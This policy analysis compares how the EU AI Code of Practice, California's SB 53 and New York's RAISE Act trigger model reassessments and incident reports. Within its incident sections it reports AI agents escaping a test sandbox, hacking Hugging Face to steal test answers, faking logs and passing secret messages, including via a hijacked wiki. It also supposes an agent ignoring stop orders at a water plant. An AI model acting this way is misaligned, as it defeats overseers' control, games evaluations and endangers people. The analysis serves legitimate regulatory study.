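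The six months that signatories get when a reference model loses its status is at the other end of the range, and is too long here. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months anyway, so an equally slow response to new evidence would add very little. Two to three months seems reasonable for a full reassessment, and about a month if most of the earlier results are still valid.

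Even a month may be too long to leave a dangerous model unchanged. Outside evaluators who find a jailbreak can normally publish it 30 business days after telling the company, so attackers could learn of it before the reassessment is complete. The Code does not state whether the company may keep selling the model in the meantime, but two Measures limit how long it can wait:

- Measure 1.2 requires signatories to adjust their safeguards continuously in light of monitoring and incidents. The company should therefore start repairing the filter at once.
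- Measure 4.2 requires action as soon as the company can reasonably foresee unacceptable risks. With an estimate of 80 against a limit of 10, it can foresee them before running a single new test, and should cut off the reseller immediately. With an estimate of 10.8, it has a better case for leaving the model available while it checks the figures.

The company may still have to complete the update even if it repairs the filter quickly. Measure 7.6 applies when the justification "has been" undermined, and it has no exception for problems the company has since fixed, though the company might argue that its justification holds again once the filter is back at 99%. The company also needs evidence that the repair works against determined attackers, which the lighter automated tests may not provide. If most earlier results are still valid, the update may require fairly little extra work.

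### Vague conditions and the case for discretion

The list of conditions in the Model Report could make the trigger much clearer. In the worked example, the company might write that its justification fails if the model scores above 50% with any publicly available tools, if the filter stops less than 97% of harmful requests, or if anyone can use the model without an identity check. Its staff could check all three conditions, and the AI Office could compare them with later events.

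The company might instead write that its justification fails if "the risk profile changes significantly". That is also a condition, and Measure 7.2 neither requires conditions to be measurable nor sets a minimum number of them. But staff could not tell when it had been met without first deciding whether the change was significant, which is almost the same as deciding whether the justification has been materially undermined. The clearest of the five grounds would then add nothing to the general test. Companies also have a perverse incentive to write vague conditions, because precise ones give the AI Office more to hold them to.

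Risk tiers partly make up for vague conditions, because Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable. Even if its list of conditions were useless, the company in the example would have to respond when its model passed the 50% tier. But tiers need only be defined in terms of capabilities. Vague conditions are a bigger problem when the justification depends on safeguards or access, because the Code doesn't require a measurable threshold for either.

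Industry submissions argued for discretion during the drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, published in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to reporting every six months on whether companies' frameworks were adequate and being followed. It called for Model Reports to be updated "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission on the next draft, warned that inflexible provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit.

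This concern is reasonable. A false alarm about one model takes specialist staff away from work on others. The company usually knows the model and its safeguards better than the regulator does. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If the laboratory questions leak into training data, a score above 50% may show only that the model has memorised the answers. And a company that must act at 50% has a reason to choose a test on which its model does poorly.

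These are good arguments against putting the same numerical triggers in the Code for every company. They are weaker arguments for vague conditions, because each signatory chooses its own and can revise them when it updates the report. The general test also still applies if a company's precise conditions overlook something.

The AI Office can press for better conditions when it receives a Model Report. According to the European Commission, the Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these dialogues as the Office's preferred first step. If they fail, the Office can use its formal powers, which include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised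 to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not fully implemented every commitment immediately after signing. That promise would be a weak justification for submitting a Model Report with no usable conditions in late 2026.

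## Triggers that California and New York leave developers to write

If a signatory of the EU Code writes vague conditions into its Model Report, the general test in Measure 7.6 still applies. California and New York have no such test, so a large developer's duty to reassess a model depends almost entirely on the wording of its own framework.

### The provision on updates

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the sixth of the ten subjects a framework must cover is "revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework, including any criteria that trigger updates" (SB 53 § 22757.12(a)(6), RAISE Act § 1421(1)(f)). The developer must also describe how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report. New York copied California's provision almost word for word.

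These updates are to the framework, so a company could cover the subject by listing events that would make it revise its rules, without listing any that would make it retest a model. Triggers for reassessing a model can appear elsewhere in a framework, such as in the sections on capability thresholds or incidents, but neither law specifically requires them there.

The word "any" weakens the provision further. It most naturally means "criteria, if the developer has them". A regulator could argue that it means "every", which would require a company to disclose all the criteria it uses, but not to have any. Under either reading, a company with no update criteria could write only that it reviews its framework once a year, which the law already requires. The part about modified models has no such qualifier, so a developer does need some method for deciding when a modification is substantial.

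### How a company's sentence becomes a legal duty

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce the company's promises with civil penalties. Suppose four companies each confirm on 1 June that a jailbreak defeats the filter meant to stop their model from helping with biological weapons. Their frameworks differ in only one sentence (the wording is invented).

| Sentence in the framework | What the company owes |
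|---|---|
| "We will repeat our biological evaluations within 30 days of confirming a jailbreak that defeats the filter." | New evaluations by 1 July |
| "We will reassess a model if its risk profile changes materially." | A reassessment, if the change is material |
| "We may conduct further evaluations where appropriate." | No new evaluation |
| No sentence on the subject | No new evaluation |

If the first company misses its deadline, a state attorney general can prove the breach from two dates. Good faith is no defense, because that exception covers only false or misleading statements. If the company also claims publicly that it has followed its framework, the claim could be a separate violation.

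The second company also has a duty, but the state would have to show that the jailbreak materially changed the model's risk. The other two could do nothing and still comply with this provision. The company that made the most careful promise therefore has the greatest legal exposure.

Only the framework published under the statute has this effect. Several developers also have voluntary safety policies, and breaking a promise in one is not by itself a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk might still apply. If a company advertised a voluntary policy of retesting models after every jailbreak but never intended to follow it, a regulator could treat the policy as misleading. The regulator would find it much harder to pursue a company that intended to retest but fell behind.

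### New York's demand for detail

The New York State Senate text requires detail on how a developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. For example, a framework's only passage on updates might be "We revisit this document as the science of AI safety develops." That arguably describes an approach, as California requires, but it would probably fail in New York because it does not explain who revisits the document, how often, or what counts as a development. "Handles" also suggests what the company does in practice, while an approach could be little more than an intention.

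But a detailed description need not contain a trigger. A developer could write, "Our safety team reviews this framework every January, and we have no criteria for updating it sooner." That is a weak policy, but it is a reasonably complete description of how the company handles updates.

New York's wording matters more for a company that already has triggers but doesn't publish them. Suppose a developer has an unpublished rule that staff must retest a safeguard within two weeks of any confirmed jailbreak. In California, the company could probably describe its general approach to safeguards without mentioning the rule, but in New York it would be hard to call a description detailed if it left the rule out. Once the rule is in the framework, the company has to comply with it.

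The wording could therefore make some existing practices legally binding. It also gives a cautious legal department a reason to drop the internal rule or call it guidance. A company that keeps the rule may be able to redact the details from the public version.

The difference will first matter when the RAISE Act takes effect in January. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names California's law and the EU Code among the rules it is designed to meet, but does not mention New York's. It outlines the stages of an internal plan for responding to safety incidents. After an investigation, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons. A New York regulator could reasonably ask who decides whether a retrospective is needed, and on what grounds.

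### What the companies have written

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a document that serves as both its California framework and the public summary of its EU one. According to OpenAI (2026), the company still bases its approach to the most serious risks on an internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes practices that go beyond the law. The second version of that policy dates from April 2025.

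Anthropic separates its compliance and voluntary documents more sharply. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. Its better-known safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary, and a footnote leaves SB 53's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks". The table below quotes the voluntary policy, so it shows what Anthropic has volunteered to do, not what California could enforce. The Compliance Framework may have different triggers.

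The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is undated. It must be fairly recent, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies and was updated in December 2025, still quotes the previous version.

| | Anthropic (voluntary policy) | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Version 2, undated |
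| **Events that prompt a new assessment or report** | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model; discovery that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks | For models "subject to the EU AI Act", reasonable grounds to believe the case for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | "a change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment"; certain new or upgraded releases |
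| **Events that prompt a revision of the framework** | None listed; Anthropic will "continually update the RSP as we learn more" | "factors considered by OpenAI's legal function", such as new law, new capabilities and "other incidents affecting the industry" | "developments in both the technology and our understanding" |
| **Fixed interval** | Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Framework assessment "at least once every 12 months"; six-monthly decision on updating reports for the most capable models | Framework review "at least annually" |
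| **Misuse evidence named as a trigger for reassessment** | No | No | Not among the examples given |

OpenAI's trigger comes almost directly from the EU Code. Its examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. This list is shorter than the Code's, omitting near misses and advances in testing, but the trigger's general test is not limited to the examples.

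The larger gap is that OpenAI's commitment covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. That includes models it sells worldwide, but probably not a model it offers only in the United States. For such a model, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations". It might do so, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, but it does not commit to an evaluation in either case.

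For covered models, however, combining the documents means that California could in principle enforce a trigger OpenAI wrote for the EU, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework. If new evidence undermined the reasons for accepting a model's biological risks and OpenAI did no new assessment, the state could sue OpenAI for not following its framework, without waiting for the AI Office. OpenAI might reply that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk. That would be a good defense if the evidence concerned election manipulation, which the state's definition leaves out, but not if it concerned biological weapons.

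Meta declined to sign the EU Code, but its trigger has no geographical limit. It promises to update its report on a model "promptly" after a material change in circumstances. Its two examples are the model's involvement in a "major incident" and its deployment with more affordances, such as a move from closed to open release. The promise concerns the report, but Meta could hardly describe how a past assessment had changed without doing some new assessment. If Meta has a model above the state threshold and uses the document containing this promise as its state framework, its wording is broader than OpenAI's for a model sold only in America.

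Anthropic has the most regular schedule of the three. Its Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model and present evidence on each model's capabilities and safeguards. An older model should therefore get some review at least every six months, although the policy does not require fresh tests each time. Between reports, only two events prompt a separate analysis, and both involve models that are more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones. New evidence that an older model's safeguards are weak can wait for the next report. This schedule is also in the voluntary policy, so missing a Risk Report would not by itself violate SB 53.

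All three companies monitor for misuse or describe incidents as evidence about risk. Anthropic, for instance, lists threat intelligence among its safeguards, and OpenAI uses monitoring after release to help decide whether it needs more protections. But neither promises to reassess a model if it finds people misusing it.

METR's comparison covers another nine companies. All twelve policies had provisions on updating the policy itself, but only nine covered when or how often models would be evaluated. Those nine included Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, but not xAI. xAI's policy set out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is a weak basis for a legal duty. The comparison dates from just before SB 53 took effect, when these policies were voluntary, and the companies may have tightened their wording since. xAI's wording matters particularly because, by Epoch AI's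 count, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies with models known to exceed the state threshold in May 2026.

METR's template offers much broader wording that any company can use. It suggests a full reassessment whenever there are material changes to a model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, or to the decision to accept its risks "or its underlying assumptions". A failed filter would usually change one of those assumptions. A company that copied METR's wording into its state framework would have roughly the same duty in California and New York that signatories have in the EU.

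### The case for self-written triggers

Even developers struggle to write good criteria for their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. It revised the threshold again in July to address the possibility that AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. In the July version, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature writing the same threshold into a statute would probably have made similar mistakes, and would have taken much longer to fix them.

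A developer can change a trigger it wrote itself more quickly than a legislature can change one set in law. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting in January 2027, to three of the law's definitions, including "frontier model". The legislature then decides whether to act on them.

Developers can also write triggers that suit how they release their models. Meta sometimes lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). After that, it cannot reliably withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so it makes sense for Meta to treat the move from closed to open release as a trigger. A trigger based on filter failures or customer checks would be more useful for a company that offers its models only through its own servers.

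These arguments are strongest for capability thresholds, which depend on fast-changing tests, and weaker for simple events. A legislature does not need to know how to measure biological expertise to require a reassessment after a developer confirms that its main safeguard has failed. Companies could still add their own triggers to a short statutory list, much as signatories of the EU Code choose when to run lighter evaluations.

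An analysis for the California State Assembly raises a broader concern about regulating too early, quoting the International AI Safety Report's warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This concern is a good reason for caution about requiring a particular safeguard, but a much weaker reason not to require reassessments, since a reassessment is a way to obtain the missing evidence. Reassessing takes time and money, which a badly chosen trigger could waste, but it does not commit the company to a safeguard that may prove useless.

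Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. An agency could write triggers faster than a legislature and would not share a developer's interest in keeping them weak. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to write triggers. New York's DIGIT has wider rule-making powers, but it is unclear whether they include writing triggers.

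### The incentive to write vaguely

As with the conditions in an EU Model Report, vague wording is safer for the company, because it risks a penalty whenever its staff miss a precise trigger. A lawyer asked to limit the company's liability would replace "will" with "may", remove the deadlines and add "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework has several such phrases. Even under its EU-based trigger, OpenAI commits to updating the report "as appropriate" once it has done an assessment.

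A company may write a vague trigger because it is unsure which events will matter, because it wants its experts to judge each case, or because it wants to avoid the work. The state cannot easily tell which reason applies, since the same wording would suit all three.

The law also gives companies a reason to put only the minimum in their legally binding framework and leave more ambitious promises to a voluntary policy. This has some benefit, because if every safety promise were enforceable, companies might stop making the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about their plans. But the state may be unable to enforce a safety policy that readers admire.

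Defenders of the state laws can argue that making every framework public presses developers to include triggers. Journalists, customers and researchers can compare the frameworks, and a company with no triggers will look careless beside one that has them. Organisations outside the industry already grade these documents. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may well care about a poor grade, but the pressure is likely to be weaker on a company whose customers mostly want a cheap and capable model.

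The EU Code may do more than publicity to shape these triggers. A company that sells in both markets has to write a trigger for its EU Framework anyway, and using it in the California framework too saves running two systems. OpenAI included the EU trigger in its California framework but restricted it to models covered by EU law, which limits the effect.

In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law does not achieve this for reassessment triggers, because companies must report but can have very different triggers or none. The legislature could have fixed much of the problem without writing technical criteria, by requiring each framework to state at least one event after which the developer will reassess a deployed model. Some companies would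 still have chosen a poor trigger.

### Changing the triggers, with 30 days to publish

Both laws let a developer amend its framework at any time, without approval or advance notice. The developer only has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

In California and New York, a developer that deletes its own trigger for redoing a risk assessment may no longer have any duty to redo one. Signatories of the EU Code can also rewrite their Frameworks, but the Code's general test still applies to them.

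A developer's deadline for publishing a change can fall after the deadline for the tests it promised. Suppose the company that promised new biological evaluations within 30 days of a confirmed jailbreak confirms one on 1 June, so the tests are due by 1 July. If it deletes the promise on 15 June, it has until 15 July to publish the change, and its website may still show the abandoned promise on 1 July.

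Neither statute specifies which version applies in the meantime. The company could argue that the change took effect on 15 June, since otherwise the 30 days allowed for publication would serve no purpose. The state could reply that the company's duty arose on 1 June, when the old promise was in force, and that leaving the old text online while ignoring it misled the public. The state seems to have the better case, because the triggering event came before the change. Its case would be much weaker if the company had deleted the promise in May.

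The justification is a limited safeguard because the laws set no standard for it. "Our tests take longer than 30 days to do well" would qualify, and "we no longer consider this necessary" might too. The company must still give a reason in public, and the ban on misleading statements makes it risky to invent one. Employees who know the real reason may also report it.

Anthropic made such a change to its voluntary policy, which at first required evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round finished three days late, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. It explained that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. This is plausible, since a hurried evaluation can easily underestimate what a model can do, but the company also missed its own deadline and then gave itself twice as long. If the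 policy had been a binding framework under SB 53, the late evaluation could have been a violation, but the longer interval would have been lawful as soon as Anthropic adopted it, provided it published the change and its reasons in time.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The rewritten policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It keeps narrower commitments to delay, for instance if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the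 pace. People can reasonably disagree with that argument, but it is a serious public justification, and the state laws would require no more for a change of the same size to a binding framework.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the May version changed the events that prompt a separate analysis of an individual model. Some revisions made the policy stricter. The April version, for example, gave the company's oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. Frequent revision can therefore be a sign that a company is learning, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a reassessment was due, because one must first establish which version applied on the day of the event.

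Anthropic publishes each new version of this policy on or before the day it takes effect, which avoids the gap in the 30-day rule. OpenAI's framework allows the full 30 days for material updates. A state could close the gap by requiring that no change take effect until the developer publishes it, and that no change cancel a reassessment already due. Developers could still correct a bad trigger within a day, but they could no longer quietly drop one after it had been met.

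## Serious incidents and near misses as triggers

The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all define which incidents developers must report to an authority. Only the EU Code links those incidents to the risk assessment, along with some events that nobody has to report. California and New York let developers choose what triggers a reassessment of a model.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

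- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough. The word "indirectly" matters for model developers, because another company's product usually stands between the model and the person harmed.

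Measure 9.3 of the Code sorts incidents into four classes, each with its own deadline for a first report. The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline | Also in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No |
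| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The class for cybersecurity breaches, on its face, goes beyond the AI Act's definition of "serious incident". If spies copy a model's weights but never use them, the theft causes no deaths or infrastructure failures. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation of the terms they define, including "serious incident". On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline therefore applies only to breaches that also lead to one of the outcomes in the Act's definition.

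The narrow reading is probably right as a matter of law, because the glossary is explicit and a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory duty. But the drafters may not have intended it. The other three deadlines match those in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, so the drafters seem to have added the cybersecurity class deliberately. They also named the theft of model weights, which by itself seldom causes any of the outcomes the Act lists.

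The definition of a serious incident covers more breaches than it seems to. A breach that exposes personal data may infringe EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and a costly attack may count as serious harm to property. A signatory that is unsure whether a breach qualifies has little reason not to report it, since the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

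Official guidance does not settle the matter. The Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a form for those reports on 4 November 2025, but the form mainly helps companies that have already decided to report.

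Two OpenAI cases from September 2026 suggest that the threshold for reporting an incident is still unclear in practice. In the first, researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission would not disclose when OpenAI sent the report, and that neither side has explained which duty it was meant to satisfy. In the second case, a security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident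 must be to require one.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

Both states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- **Weights:** unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
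- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If spies steal a model's weights, or a model copies itself to an outside server, the developer need not tell either state unless someone is hurt or the model deceived the developer in the way that provision describes.

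The first large test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report this under any state law. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have used deception. They also think the incident may have fallen outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. They consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, since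 the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

California's Office of Emergency Services reached the same conclusion. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Later that month, however, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs is very close to what the provision on deception describes. The provision also requires an incident to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, but the incident need not cause great damage. These agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with no apparent human direction. Those are two of the three kinds of conduct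 in the definition of catastrophic risk, though the incident didn't reach the scale the definition requires. A regulator could reasonably have decided that OpenAI had to report the incident, particularly after the August findings.

The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law. The state attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack.

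### Whether a catastrophic risk can materialise in a smaller harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but the provision on catastrophic harm refers only to "harm" that results when such a risk materializes.

Suppose a man uses a frontier model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded station. Because the ventilation happens to be running at full power, eight people die instead of hundreds. On a strict reading, the risk did not materialise, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading, it did materialise, because the foreseen attack took place and caused harm, so the developer must report it.

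The looser reading has some support. The legislature wrote "harm" when it could have repeated the figure of 50. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control apply after a single injury, so it would be odd if eight deaths in a chemical attack did not count. SB 53's findings also describe incident reports as a way to alert the authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks", and reports would do little to serve that purpose if they covered only disasters that were already public.

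But the strict reading fits the definition better. The size of the harm is part of what makes a risk catastrophic, so a risk of more than 50 casualties most naturally materialises when there are more than 50 casualties. Arnold and Llerena seem to read the provision this way too, and criticise the bar as exceptionally high for such a basic report. If this reading is right, the developer in this example might have no duty to report at all, because the attacker didn't steal the weights and the model didn't escape anyone's control or deceive its developer.

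No court has settled this, as far as the public record shows. A developer in that position would be wise to report anyway, because the state asks for very little information and wrongly deciding not to report could lead to a penalty. Neither reading covers an attack that fails completely, since the provision requires some harm.

### One incident, three deadlines

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. Suppose an incident counts under the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 1 March 2027, an AI agent running the pumps at a Dutch water plant carries on after staff order it to stop, and a chlorine leak kills a worker. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer that has signed the EU Code and sells the model in New York.

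| Date | What the developer learns | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent was running on its model | EU: 13 March, because a person died |
| 5 March, noon | Logs show that the agent ignored two orders to stop | New York: 8 March, noon |
| 6 March, noon | The agent is ignoring orders at a second plant, with staff still inside | Both states: 7 March, noon |
| 9 March | Investigators conclude that loss of control caused the death | California: 24 March |

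The EU deadline starts first because the developer only has to know that its model was involved and suspect that the model led to the death. If the leak had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the water supply, the developer would have had to report by 5 March.

New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that word. The developer would argue that it discovered the incident on 9 March. The state could argue for 5 March, which would move the deadline to 20 March.

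The 24-hour deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer reports to the appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, so here it would probably call the Dutch emergency services.

The EU also requires much more information than the states do. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. The states do not ask for a root cause on their short incident forms. Developers and members of the public can file California incident reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

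### From the root cause to a reassessment in the EU

Under Measure 9.2, signatories must investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". Under the glossary's definition, an incident is resolved only once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks related to it. A company that had repaired the damage and compensated the victims would still have to update the AI Office every four weeks until it had also assessed and mitigated those risks.

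This assessment can be less than the full process, which Measure 7.6 requires only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Whether it has will often depend on the root cause. If the company that built the water plant's software had forgotten to connect the stop button, the model would have behaved as expected, and the developer could probably explain why its justification still held. If the model had learned to ignore commands that interrupted a long task, the developer would have to run the full process, because the same tendency could appear wherever customers use the model as an agent.

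The initial report does not have to include the root cause, and a thorough investigation could take weeks. The developer should decide whether to reassess without waiting for the final report. In the example, logs showing that the agent ignored two orders would be good reason to test the model for that behaviour immediately.

Measure 1.3 sets a higher bar for reviewing the Framework after an incident than for reassessing a model. An incident that casts doubt on one argument about one model could therefore require a reassessment of that model but not a review of the Framework. This is sensible because an incident is direct evidence about the model but only sometimes evidence that the developer's rules are bad.

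### Near misses

If an alarm had given the worker at the water plant time to escape and the leak had done no serious damage, the event would have been a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. The model would still have failed to follow the same orders, so the developer would have had nearly the same reason to doubt its risk assessment.

Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they must mention them in a serious incident report if the near misses form a pattern that can reasonably be linked to the incident. In the EU, a near miss can therefore require a new risk assessment without requiring immediate notice to the regulator. The AI Office would then learn of the near miss from the updated Model Report, if the signatory decides that an update is due.

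This also makes the dispute about cybersecurity breaches less important for reassessment. Even if the theft of a model's weights is not a serious incident, it is almost certainly a near miss, because whoever holds the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model in an attack. The developer's justification for accepting the model's risks may well have depended on outsiders being unable to get the weights.

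The Code's definition of a near miss is very broad because it doesn't require the incident to have been likely. A pharmacist who notices that a chatbot has suggested a fatal dose has arguably prevented a serious incident, and with hundreds of millions of users, such cases probably occur every day. The Code cannot sensibly require a full reassessment each time. A near miss should count as a trigger if it reveals something the assessment did not allow for, such as a safeguard that failed, an unexpected behaviour or a much higher error rate than the company had assumed.

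### Incidents involving similar models

Measure 7.6 also covers incidents and near misses involving a "similar model". The glossary defines this as a general-purpose model that the signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, based on the public or private information available to it. The similar model can belong to another company and need not be powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

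If a competitor's model had run the water plant, other signatories with similar models would have had to consider whether theirs would also ignore an order to stop. Developers use similar training methods, so one company's accident can be good evidence about another's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts by their own models within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

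Other developers may not know enough to judge whether an incident affects their own risk assessments, because incident reports to the AI Office are confidential and press accounts rarely explain which safeguards were on or what instructions the agents had. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review media reports, research papers and incident databases when tracking serious incidents, but mainly to find incidents involving their own models. The AI Office could help by passing on the technical lessons from the reports it receives. Measure 2.1 already requires signatories to consider relevant information from the Office when identifying risks.

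The provision on similar models may also help with incidents during development. A signatory cannot update the Model Report of a model that has never been on the market, because it need not have written one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an unreleased research model (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). But the definition of a similar model does not require release. So if a company's research model escapes a test, the company should check whether any model it sells is similar enough to do the same. The company might answer that the research model is much more capable and so not similar. That would be a fair answer about hacking skill but a weaker one about a tendency to cheat on tests, which the two models might share.

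*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Next Web's article on the wiki assumes that Article 55's duties begin when a model goes on the market, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. Commitment 9 of the Code applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and one of the Code's recitals counts development before release as part of that lifecycle. This supports a duty for signatories to report incidents that occur before release, but only if the Act's own duties also apply then.

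In October 2026, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had gained access to outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Those subjects bear directly on whether the companies' risk assessments are still reliable, but the Commission has not announced that either company must redo one.

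### After a report in California and New York

Under the state laws, the developer of the water plant's model could file both reports on time and never test the model again, unless it had committed to new tests in its own framework. Neither law mentions near misses or incidents involving other companies' models.

New York's oversight office, DIGIT, could partly change this by using its power under section 1429 of the RAISE Act to consider further reporting requirements. The section's examples include "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma after "information" may be a mistake, in which case the example refers to plans for sharing information after an incident, not to the information itself. The ambiguity makes little difference, because the examples are not exhaustive.

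DIGIT could use this power to require a follow-up report 60 days after each incident, covering the root cause, whether the developer has reassessed the model and, if not, why. The developer could still decide against a reassessment, but giving a false reason could breach the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

By early December 2026, neither California nor New York had published a summary of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's DIGIT from 1 January 2028. Both will contain anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and the individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which model was involved in an incident or whether its developer assessed it again. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's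 state privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

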